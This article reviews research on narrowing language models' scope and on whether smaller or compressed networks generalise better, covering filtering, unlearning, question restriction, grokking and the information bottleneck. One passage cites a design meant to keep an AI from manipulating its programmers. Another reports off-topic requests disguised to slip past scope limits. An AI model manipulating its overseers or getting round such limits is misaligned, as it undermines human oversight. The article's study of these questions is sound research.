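| Facts behind the errors | Facts absent from the training text | Facts present in the training text |
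| Memory | No limit in the singleton theorem | A fixed number of bits per fact |
| Task | Generating an answer | Judging whether a claim is true |
| Condition on the model | Calibrated after pretraining | As accurate as its memory allows |
| Unseen claims | Some are true, and a calibrated model has to guess at them | All count as false, so a model with enough memory can reject them |
| Main remedy | Scoring that rewards abstention | More memory for the facts, or an external store |

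The scoring account and the memory account can both be right, because they predict errors on different questions. If a model is trained on a phone book, asking it for the number of someone who isn't listed tests the scoring account, while asking for a listed number tests the memory account. SimpleQA can't separate the two, because its results don't show which answers were in a model's training text.

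## The case for limiting what a system covers

A system too small to store a whole phone book can cover just the first part of the alphabet. It then makes no mistakes about the people it covers, and it needs only one short rule to decline questions about everyone else. In theory, smaller cuts in coverage also help. If a system with 1,000 bits covers 50 people instead of 100, it has 20 bits per person instead of 10, and the number of wrong phone numbers it accepts as correct falls from about 9,800 per person to about 10.

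A developer can limit what a system may model, what text it trains on, what stays in its weights after training, or which questions it answers. These limits differ in whether they free memory and in what happens when someone asks about an excluded subject.

### What a system may model

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a restricted way that rules out the best possible predictions. If the AI can rewrite itself, its goals must also give it no reason to lift the restriction.

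Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a "genie", an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. This one may model minds only with an approved set of simple models. The purpose is safety rather than accuracy. An AI with no detailed model of its programmers would have trouble manipulating them, and it would not simulate people so closely that the simulations might themselves be conscious. It could still be very good with materials and machines, although the entry describes the restriction as severe. A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of ability, and argues that an AI that becomes dangerous once it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault.

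Another difficulty Yudkowsky raises is that most facts bear on many others. An AI that didn't know what was in your basement would struggle to predict everything else in the world well. A freezer there would affect the electricity bill, so an AI that predicts the bill accurately needs something that functions as a model of the freezer. Similarly, a mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime has to avoid multiplying 3 by 111. Yudkowsky accepts that a practical exclusion may not require total ignorance of the excluded subject or perfect prediction of everything else.

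His objection is weaker for random facts. If someone deletes Alice's phone number from the training data, a system can't infer it from what remains, whereas a system that has learned addition can work out a deleted sum. A scope limit should therefore work best on isolated facts and worst on anything that follows from a rule.

### Withholding a subject from training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and withheld text on biology relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They trained the filtered models on as many tokens as an unfiltered one.

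Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the standard test for this subject, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

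The filtered models did well on questions about the withheld subject when the context window contained a passage with the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

Those tests didn't show what a model writes when someone asks an open question about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) looked at this for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, hiding individual medical tokens that a classifier had identified. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Discarding whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor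 of about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

The filtered models answered common health questions rather than declining them, even though the subject had been withheld from their training. Some answers were nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others were "mostly coherent yet totally false". A language model rated the answers at least ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model.

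Abstention was easy to add, however. Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The filtered models, which had been trained without the medical tokens, refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because a filtered model only has to distinguish tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

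This supports the argument about Māori, that a model can easily recognise a gap in its knowledge when the gap is a whole subject. However, the model trained without medical documents refused general questions almost as often as medical ones, although it also lacked most medical knowledge.

Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

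### Stopping at a date

Other developers exclude everything written after a certain year from a model's training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including one with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Their main use is testing forecasts, because an ordinary model's training data may already include the outcome.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from library books. When they trained it to follow instructions, they built the example answers from words in old source texts to keep out modern language.

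They then asked TypewriterLM about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. For events after its cutoff, it gave the right year and some further correct detail 0.1% of the time. One leak concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. It probably came from a later volume of a mining series that began in 1882, since catalogues can date a series by the year it started.

So the cutoff kept out later events quite well, but the model knew little about earlier ones, getting only 6.2% of them right by the same standard. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and nearly twice as much training, got 34.5% of the events before its own cutoff right.

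TypewriterLM also scored lower on a test of common sense than GPT-2 XL, a modern-text model with about a fifth as many parameters (36.1% against 48.8%). Much of the difference came from the style of the questions. When Luo and colleagues picked questions on timeless subjects and rewrote them in older prose, TypewriterLM scored 40.0% and GPT-2 XL scored 41.2%. Neither result isolates the effect of scope, because the historical text was also scarcer and full of scanning errors.

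Luo and colleagues scored an invented answer and an "I don't know" alike, so their results don't show how often the model made things up about the years after 1913. The model's probabilities did reflect the cutoff. Descriptions of earlier events took 1.24 bits per byte of text to encode and descriptions of later events took 1.60, while a modern model showed no such rise over time. But a model doesn't necessarily use a signal like this to abstain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that chat models may report a cutoff that is too early and still hallucinate about events far beyond their training period.

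### Removing a subject afterwards

Unlearning is an attempt to remove a subject from a trained model. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU, which trains a model to produce random internal activity on text about the unwanted subject and to process other text as before. At first, the unlearned models predicted medical text much worse than the filtered ones. But when they then trained the models on medical papers, the largest unlearned model needed a thirteenth as much text as the token-filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

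Much of the medical knowledge was evidently still in the weights. RMU seems to block the use of knowledge rather than erase it. If so, it frees little memory for anything else.

O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with circuit breaking, another method that disrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it, although the same training did not restore the missing knowledge in filtered models. Before that training, circuit breaking also made models fail questions when the answer was in the passage provided. A person who knew nothing about the subject could have copied the answer from the passage, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain these failures.

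It is harder to tell whether unlearned models make confident errors, because multiple-choice scores and prediction loss don't distinguish an invented answer from an admission of ignorance. Neither method of removing knowledge trains a model to abstain, so a developer would probably have to add that training separately, as Rathi and Radford did with their filtered models.

### Limiting the questions

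The easiest way to limit a system is to restrict what it answers without changing what it knows. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to do this. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising text, and refuse everything else. The methods that involved training used only mathematics and programming requests as examples of what to refuse.

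| Method | Valid requests refused | Maths and programming refused | Other off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Training on example answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Refusing the right questions is itself a generalisation problem. A model trained on refusal examples learned to refuse mathematics but accepted most other off-topic requests. Yunis and colleagues found that this training worked much better when the examples were more varied.

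Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried a similar approach in *Scoping LLMs* (2025), restricting two small Llama models to science and mathematics. Instructions in the prompt either had little effect or harmed performance on all subjects. A classifier that read the models' internal activity cut accuracy on other subjects to 5% or less, mostly by making the models refuse. But it also made them wrongly refuse some science questions, which lowered science accuracy by 6.5% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 18% in the 1-billion-parameter one. The classifier had the advantage of being trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark.

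Before any restriction, the larger model got only 48% of the science questions right. Refusing history questions did nothing to improve its physics.

Larger models recognise plain off-topic questions better, but they still accept disguised ones. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models in each of 21 roles, using valid questions, plain off-topic questions and off-topic questions reworded to look relevant. In English, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen-3 accepted 99% of valid questions and refused 99% of plain off-topic ones, but refused only 29% of the disguised ones. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also 27% of the valid ones.

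*SCOPE* (2026) proposes a gate that rejects unsuitable requests before the model starts to write. The developer sets the gate's threshold using only valid requests, which helps control how many valid requests are rejected but doesn't by itself guarantee how many off-topic ones are caught.

### Are narrower systems more reliable?

None of these experiments compares a medical or legal model with an otherwise identical general one and counts the false statements each makes. In a fair test, both models would have the same number of parameters, the same training compute, training text of equal quality and no search tool. Abstentions would be counted separately, since a model can also make fewer false statements by refusing more questions.

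The filtering experiments come closest to testing the reliability claim. They removed one subject while keeping the model's size the same, and the models showed no clear gain in the remaining subjects. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the tests could easily miss a gain. In the phone book example, removing 8 people raises the memory for each remaining person from 10 bits to about 10.9, and the false numbers that pass as true fall from about 9,800 per person to 5,300. But both systems would score above 99.8% on four-option questions whose wrong answers were random numbers.

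Rathi and Radford also report a case where small specialised models beat a larger general one, although the task was to spot medical tokens in text rather than to state facts. The score combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect. The general model, with 395 million parameters, scored 0.794, while a 65-million-parameter model trained only on educational web pages scored 0.808. Replacing the smaller model with a pair, one reading forwards and one backwards, raised the score to 0.830. Making medical papers half of the training text added only 0.004 and slightly lowered the score on a separate test set. Larger versions reached 0.856. Narrower training text therefore contributed the least of any step, and most of the advantage came from other changes in design, training text and size.

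Retrieval can also make a specialised system look better than its training alone would. In the test by O'Brien and colleagues, models that lacked knowledge of the relevant biology did well when given the right passage. If a medical assistant that searches clinical guidelines makes fewer errors than a general chatbot without search, access to the guidelines may account for the whole difference. Giving the chatbot the same guidelines would show how much of the difference remains.

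## Whether smaller networks generalise better

According to the argument for limits, a network too small to store its training examples will learn the rule behind them. One can test this by training networks of several sizes on the same problems and seeing which networks solve similar problems withheld from training.

### Four withheld problems

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four transformers that read and write one character at a time. The first task was to add and subtract single digits, which makes 200 problems. They withheld 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 from training, then tested the networks on each of these ten times. In the second task, the networks had to learn 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". In the third, the networks trained on both sets at once.

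| Parameters | Arithmetic only: withheld problems | Capitals only | Both: addition | Both: withheld problems | Both: capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 31.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 95.0% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

(The counts are for the arithmetic task. The other tasks use more characters, which adds a few parameters.)

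When trained on arithmetic alone, every network solved its training problems, but only the smallest solved the withheld ones. The 5,260-parameter network got a couple of the withheld additions right early in training but later got them wrong. When Barron and White added the capitals, the smallest network failed at both tasks, and no network solved the withheld problems.

Barron and White are cautious about the smallest network's success. When they gave it problems with numbers up to 19, it got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right, so they call its success narrow extrapolation and not generalisation. (The test is harsh, since the network had never seen a two-digit number in a question.)

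There are other reasons for caution. Only four problems were withheld. The paper reports one result per size, the best of about 120 checks during training, and doesn't show how much results vary across random starts. The three smaller networks shared their settings, but the largest trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower.

### When the data outgrow the network

Barron and White's smallest network appears to have been large enough to memorise the arithmetic. The 196 training answers take about 830 bits to record. Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can hold by training transformers on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it took 704 bits to record. As they added strings, the amount each network stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Barron and White's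 smallest network could hold its arithmetic answers six times over.

That rate comes from networks with at least 100,000 parameters. The smallest network had trouble with 50 capitals, which suggests that it could use far less capacity than the rate implies. Still, its success doesn't show that it had no room to memorise.

Real text contains patterns, so Morris and colleagues had to separate generalisation from memorisation. They compared each trained network with a reference model of the same size, trained on far more text. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage, and also using the trained network reduces this to 70, they call the 30 bits saved unintended memorisation, meaning information about that particular passage. They count whatever both models can predict as generalisation.

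On small training sets, the networks memorised the passages. Their predictions on new text got worse as the training set approached the networks' capacity and improved once the set exceeded it, another case of double descent. With enough text, the networks completed passages from their training set no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full network has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

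The result from Morris and colleagues is some of the best evidence that limits help networks generalise, because the improvement began at a point that depended on the network's capacity. But they passed that point by adding text, and more text helps a network of any size find patterns. A developer who shrinks the network instead, keeping the text fixed, puts pressure on it to use the same stored information for many examples but gives it no extra evidence of the patterns they share.

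### Grokking

In the experiments on text, networks began to generalise as the training set grew. A network can also begin to generalise late in training on a fixed set of examples. It may answer all its training examples correctly, do no better than chance on new ones for thousands of steps, and then suddenly get nearly all the new ones right. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking.

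Most experiments on grokking use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Most also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarises an influential explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which two solutions compete inside the network. One memorises the examples, which the network learns to do quickly, while the other computes the rule and takes longer to learn. Both fit the training data, but the rule needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

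If this is right, grokking is an example of a limit leading a network to learn a rule. Some results fit this explanation well. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that five networks of the same width all grokked at about the same average weight size, although some took much longer than others to reach it. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters many times from different random starts. Increasing weight decay raised the share of runs that generalised, from 20% to 90%, but increasing it further reduced that share to zero.

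Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether small weights cause the change. They first found the norm at which a network normally grokked. Then they trained it again and rescaled the weights after every step, to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The network grokked at every norm they tried near that value, but larger weights delayed it:

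time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

where ρ is the chosen multiple. Making the norm 10% larger therefore roughly doubled the time. In a second type of network the same increase multiplied the time by about 4.5. An experimenter who stopped too early would conclude that large weights prevent generalisation, when they only postpone it.

Other experiments found that networks can learn the rule without their weights shrinking. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay learned modular arithmetic while their weight norm rose continuously. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that finding the rule might cause the weights to shrink, rather than the reverse. In its experiments, networks generalised quickly and reliably even with the norm held fixed. Generalisation depended on the size of each update relative to the weights, which weight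 decay increases by making the weights smaller.

Weight decay clearly helps with these tasks, but perhaps because it speeds up change in the network rather than because it leaves too little room to memorise. Grokking is therefore weaker evidence that limits help networks generalise than Varma's account suggests.

These results also bear on Barron and White's largest network, which never solved a withheld problem, although they trained it for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok. The learning rate was one in a million and the weight decay was 0.1. The usual implementation multiplies the two, so decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 14% over the whole run. Truong and colleagues' standard settings produce the same shrinkage in 150 steps. Slow decay can't explain why the two middle-sized networks failed, though, because they also failed in a control experiment where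 decay was initially as fast as in Truong's.

Ootani gives another reason not to rely on single runs. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the rounding errors in a calculation, yet it changed the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs, sometimes from failure to success and sometimes the reverse. Three striking effects that Ootani had seen in single runs disappeared with more random starts.

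### Memorising slowly

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied network size more systematically, with ten random starts for each network. The task was division modulo a prime number, p. For example, with p = 7, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The networks trained on half of all possible problems.

The smallest networks learned nothing useful. Somewhat larger ones generalised at once, solving new problems as soon as they could solve the training problems. Still larger ones memorised the training problems first and generalised later.

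Many networks generalised without the delay even though they had more than enough capacity to hold all their training answers. For p = 113 there are 6,328 of these answers, which take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter in their networks, well below Morris and colleagues' figure, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to hold them all.

Song and Ye's explanation is that these networks can memorise but do it slowly. They timed how long networks took to fit random answers and found

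passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers fill. A network that the answers fill to a tenth memorises them in about 37 passes, while one that they half fill needs about 3,100. If the network finds the rule before then, it never goes through a stage of pure memorising. The size at which memorising becomes the faster of the two predicted where grokking began, although the true onset was typically about a third lower.

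Barron and White's results fit this account. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the arithmetic answers would fill nearly three-quarters of the smallest network's capacity and a fifth of the next one's. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different training settings.

Song and Ye's larger networks also learned to divide, so their results do not show that small networks end up with better rules. By the fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters cut the number of passes needed to generalise by about 54%. Each pass then took about twice the computation, so the total computation was about the same. More data also removed the delay. For the largest primes they tried, 197 and 199, no size of network memorised first in all ten runs.

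### Tiny networks that repeat their work

Much of the recent enthusiasm for small networks comes from results on puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 19 million parameters depending on the version. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. A two-layer network updates the notes six times and then the draft once. This cycle repeats three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. By reusing the same two layers, TRM can pass an answer through 672 layers of computation with very few weights.

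One test used very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 for training (each shuffled in 1,000 ways that keep it valid) and 423,000 for testing. TRM solved 79.5% of the test puzzles with four layers and 10 million parameters, and 87.4% with two layers, half the parameters and twice as many updates to the notes. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects the larger version overfitted because there was so little data, but says no theory backs this up.

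Other changes mattered at least as much as removing layers. With fewer repetitions, the same 5-million-parameter network solved only 73.7% of the Sudoku puzzles. Adding attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate different parts of their input, lowered the Sudoku score to 74.7%. On large mazes, however, the network solved 85.3% with attention and none without it.

The other main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer how to transform a coloured grid from two or three examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared TRM with models from 2025:

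| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, TRM's predecessor | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network without repetition | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 with reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

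TRM won first prize for best paper, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report. But the best large systems of 2025 were already well ahead of it. Jolicoeur-Martineau also lists a purpose-built system based on Grok 4 that scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM's result is remarkable for its size, but it shows less about general reasoning than the table suggests. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a published version of TRM that scored 40%. That score depended on a vote among answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and it fell to 29.25% with one attempt per puzzle. TRM also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and it solved nothing when the researchers replaced the labels with blank or random ones. They suggest that the label may retrieve a procedure stored for that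 puzzle. If so, it is unclear how TRM would handle a puzzle for which it has no stored procedure. The language models in the table had no comparable training stage for each puzzle, and they can also do many other tasks.

### Forgetting as a limit

In *Constraint Breeds Generalization*, Chen (2025) limited how long signals last in a network without changing the number of weights. The networks were spiking networks, in which each unit adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. At each step, a unit keeps a fraction β of its total. With β = 0.5, about 3% of a signal is left after five steps, while with β = 1 the signal doesn't fade.

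The networks learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and to land a simulated spacecraft under easy physical conditions. Chen then tested the networks under harder conditions without further training. Each cell gives the average score under the easy conditions, then the average under the hardest.

| Network | Pole | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedforward | 199.0 → 60.3 | 238.9 → 58.6 |
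| Spiking, β = 0.3 | 10.9 → 20.0 | 153.6 → 28.5 |
| Spiking, β = 0.5 | 195.5 → 182.1 | 217.9 → 121.4 |
| Spiking, β = 1 | 199.9 → 186.4 | 229.1 → 125.0 |

The spiking networks that forgot nothing scored higher than those with β = 0.5 under the hardest conditions in both tasks. Chen emphasises that β = 0.5 gave the smallest drop in score, but on the pole task the drop was almost the same without forgetting (13.4 points against 13.5). Most of the advantage over the ordinary network therefore came from something in the spiking design other than forgetting.

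Another of Chen's experiments supports the idea better. Chen turned each input into a signal that either spread out or contracted over time. Under the hardest conditions of the pole task, spiking networks scored 126.3 with mild contraction, 107.6 with strong contraction and 70.3 with spreading signals. A moderate limit on the signals helped in this case, but the result gives little evidence on whether having fewer weights helps.

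### Broad tasks

For language, which requires an enormous number of rules, the evidence favours larger networks. Lavie and colleagues describe neural scaling laws as a remarkably consistent finding. As developers increase parameters, data and computation together, performance improves along a power law, so each doubling removes about the same percentage of the remaining reducible error. Language models see most of their training text only once, so this is mainly an improvement on new text.

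Larger models predict new text better partly because they know more facts, which would help even if they had learned no more rules. A fairer test of rule learning is to give models an unfamiliar rule in the prompt. In Han and colleagues' experiment with obscure programming languages, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did far better than the 8-billion-parameter version after a single example. This result covers only one task and one model family, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if large models relied more on memorised answers.

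A shortage of memory also has a different effect when the task is broad. If a single rule explains all the data, a small network can use all its weights to represent that rule. In a language, many rules apply only to rare words or specialised subjects, and a small network has to leave some of them out, just as it leaves out facts.

Developers who want a small model often train a large one first and then distil it, which means training the small model to reproduce the large one's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, was trained on answers generated by the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The practice suggests that a small network can carry out procedures it would have trouble learning from ordinary training data. However, the large model's worked answers may be better training material than most human text, so distillation isn't a clean test of this.

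Grokking experiments provide a small-scale parallel. Song and Ye cite work by Minegishi and colleagues, who took sparse subnetworks from networks that had already grokked, reset them to their initial weights and retrained them. The subnetworks learned the rule with much less delay. A small network was enough to learn the rule, but the researchers had to train the large one first to identify it.

### Where a small network wins

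The successes of small networks come from tasks with a single rule or a narrow family of puzzles, and from training sets that a larger network could quickly memorise. The test cases also resemble the training cases, as in Barron and White's test with numbers up to 19. Even then, a larger network may catch up if it trains for longer or has suitable weight decay.

A network also needs enough examples to learn the rule. Ootani's network had to multiply two pairs of digits, add the products and give the last digit of the result. When trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible problems, it failed in all ten runs. When trained on 30%, a network with the same number of parameters succeeded in all ten, so the earlier failures were due to a shortage of examples rather than a limit on the network's ability.

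Narrowing the task can make up for such a shortage. Ootani split a composite task between two specialist networks, each handling one step. With the same total amount of data, the pair succeeded in all ten runs, while a single network failed in all ten even when its training examples included the intermediate step. The specialists succeeded because each step had so few possible inputs that the training data covered most of them. They largely memorised their own small tables, and by combining the tables they solved problems that were in neither network's training data.

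## Whether compressed internal representations explain generalisation

Ootani's specialist networks succeeded because each handled few distinct inputs. A single network could get a similar benefit by treating many different inputs alike. Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Some researchers think networks generalise because their representations drop details that don't affect the answer. If so, a network with far more weights than it needs could still behave as though its memory were limited.

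### Three meanings of compression

Researchers use the word "compression" for three different things.

- Compressing representations means keeping less information about each input than the input contains.
- Compressing weights means describing a trained network in few bits, as minimum description length and compression-based bounds require.
- Compressing text means using a model's predictions to encode the text in few bits. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) adds up these costs to track how a model learns.

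A network can compress its representations or its training data without having weights that compress well. In the image classifiers that memorised random labels, the last layer's representation can be highly compressed because it needs to keep only the label, about 3.3 bits per photograph. But the weights have to store every label, so they can't be compressed nearly as much. Similarly, a model that has memorised a phone book can encode the book in almost no bits, but only because the numbers are in its weights.

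### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a definition of the ideal representation in 2000. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and T the representation. The information bottleneck method chooses the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where I(X;T) is the number of bits that T keeps about the input, I(T;Y) is the number of bits it gives about the answer, and β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth.

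Suppose a network is given a pair of digits from the addition table, with all 100 pairs equally likely, and only has to determine whether their sum is odd or even.

| What T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Total with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both digits | 6.64 | 1 | 4.64 |
| The sum | 4.03 | 1 | 2.03 |
| Whether each digit is odd or even | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

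For any β above 1, the best representation keeps only whether the sum is odd or even. The network can discard the exact digits and keep only whether each is odd or even, which leaves four cases to learn instead of 100. In general, dropping one bit halves the number of cases, so the same training set covers twice the share of them. The theory therefore implies that each bit of compression reduces the generalisation gap as much as doubling the training data, as the review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) explains.

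Random facts can't be compressed this way. If the 100 inputs are names in a phone book and no two people share a number, T has to keep all 6.64 bits, because a network that treats two names alike will get at least one of their numbers wrong.

### Fitting, then compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks move towards this ideal in two phases. In the fitting phase, each layer gained information about both the input and the answer. In the compression phase, which took up most of training, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They thought compression was why deep networks generalise.

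Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first published in 2018). They ran the original code, which trains a small network to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. The network's units use the tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. The code estimates information by dividing that range into 30 equal bins and recording only which bin each output falls into. With these settings, Saxe and colleagues also saw both phases.

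They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice and turns negative values into zero while leaving positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU on handwritten digits, using larger networks and a different estimator.

A single unit that multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh shows why. When w is small, all the outputs are close to zero and fall into a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins, so the measured information rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two outermost bins, which convey only about 1 bit. Training tends to increase the weights, so a tanh network appears to compress. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins as w grows.

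Saxe and colleagues also found similar compression when they trained tanh networks on the whole data set at once instead of in random batches. They found that simple linear networks could generalise without compressing. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews these experiments and describes two networks whose measured information changed in the same way, although one had a far wider generalisation gap. Another network compressed but still had a wide gap.

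The evidence supported a weaker version of the theory. When only some parts of the input mattered for the task, networks did lose information about the irrelevant parts, even while their total information about the input rose. But this loss happened as they learned the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

### Why the measurements depended on bins

An ordinary trained network has no randomness, so the same input always produces the same representation. This makes I(X;T), the mutual information between input and representation, a poor measure of what the network has discarded. If the input varies continuously, even one unit can usually encode it to unlimited decimal places, and I(X;T) is infinite. If the input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns and the units use tanh, different patterns almost always produce at least slightly different outputs, so I(X;T) stays at 12 bits in every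 layer throughout training.

If two patterns produce outputs of 0.99998 and 0.99999, the exact values distinguish them, but both fall into the same bin. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the measured curves approach the constant 12 bits as the bins get smaller. The reported compression was therefore partly a result of the chosen bin size.

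Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) a meaningful measure by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, so that the network itself could no longer distinguish very close values. I(X;T) is then roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that remain distinguishable. On handwritten digits, a small amount of noise left the number of errors at about 50.

Goldfeld and colleagues' simplest example has one unit and four inputs, three in one class (−3, −1 and 1) and one in the other (3). At first the weight is zero, all four outputs coincide, and T contains no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and telling all four apart takes 2 bits. Tanh then pushes the three outputs of the same class together, and once they merge, T contains only 0.81 bits. The apparent compression is inputs of the same class forming a cluster, and the researchers concluded that the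 earlier bin counts had measured this clustering.

Bin counts stop being a useful measure of clustering in larger networks. When Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit in a larger digit classifier, nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own combination of bins in every layer. The distances between representations did show clustering in the later layers.

Later studies disagree about how common compression is. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted their estimator to each network and found compression even without activation functions like tanh, though the amount varied greatly with the random starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) reports compression in modern image networks,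 using a second network to decode information from each layer. But *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review in which Geiger considers the absence of compression more likely, and a study in which Lorenzen and colleagues found compression consistently only in the output layer.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) have since given the theory a firmer mathematical basis. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, they proved a bound on the generalisation gap that depends on how much unnecessary information the hidden layers keep about the input. They describe reducing this information as one way to control the gap but not a necessary one, which is consistent with Saxe's finding that some networks generalised without compressing.

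### Superposition

Representations also have limited room, because one made of d numbers has at most d directions at right angles to one another. A network that used a separate one of these directions for each feature, such as "is in French" or "names a city", could represent only d features. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes interference, which means that an active feature slightly changes the readings for others.

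The overlap between two directions of length 1 measures this interference. If every coordinate of each direction is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, the overlap is a sum of d terms, each equal to 1/d or −1/d. The terms mostly cancel, and the average squared overlap is d × 1/d² = 1/d. With 100 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about 0.1, so reading one feature picks up about a tenth of another active one. With 400 dimensions, the typical overlap falls to 0.05.

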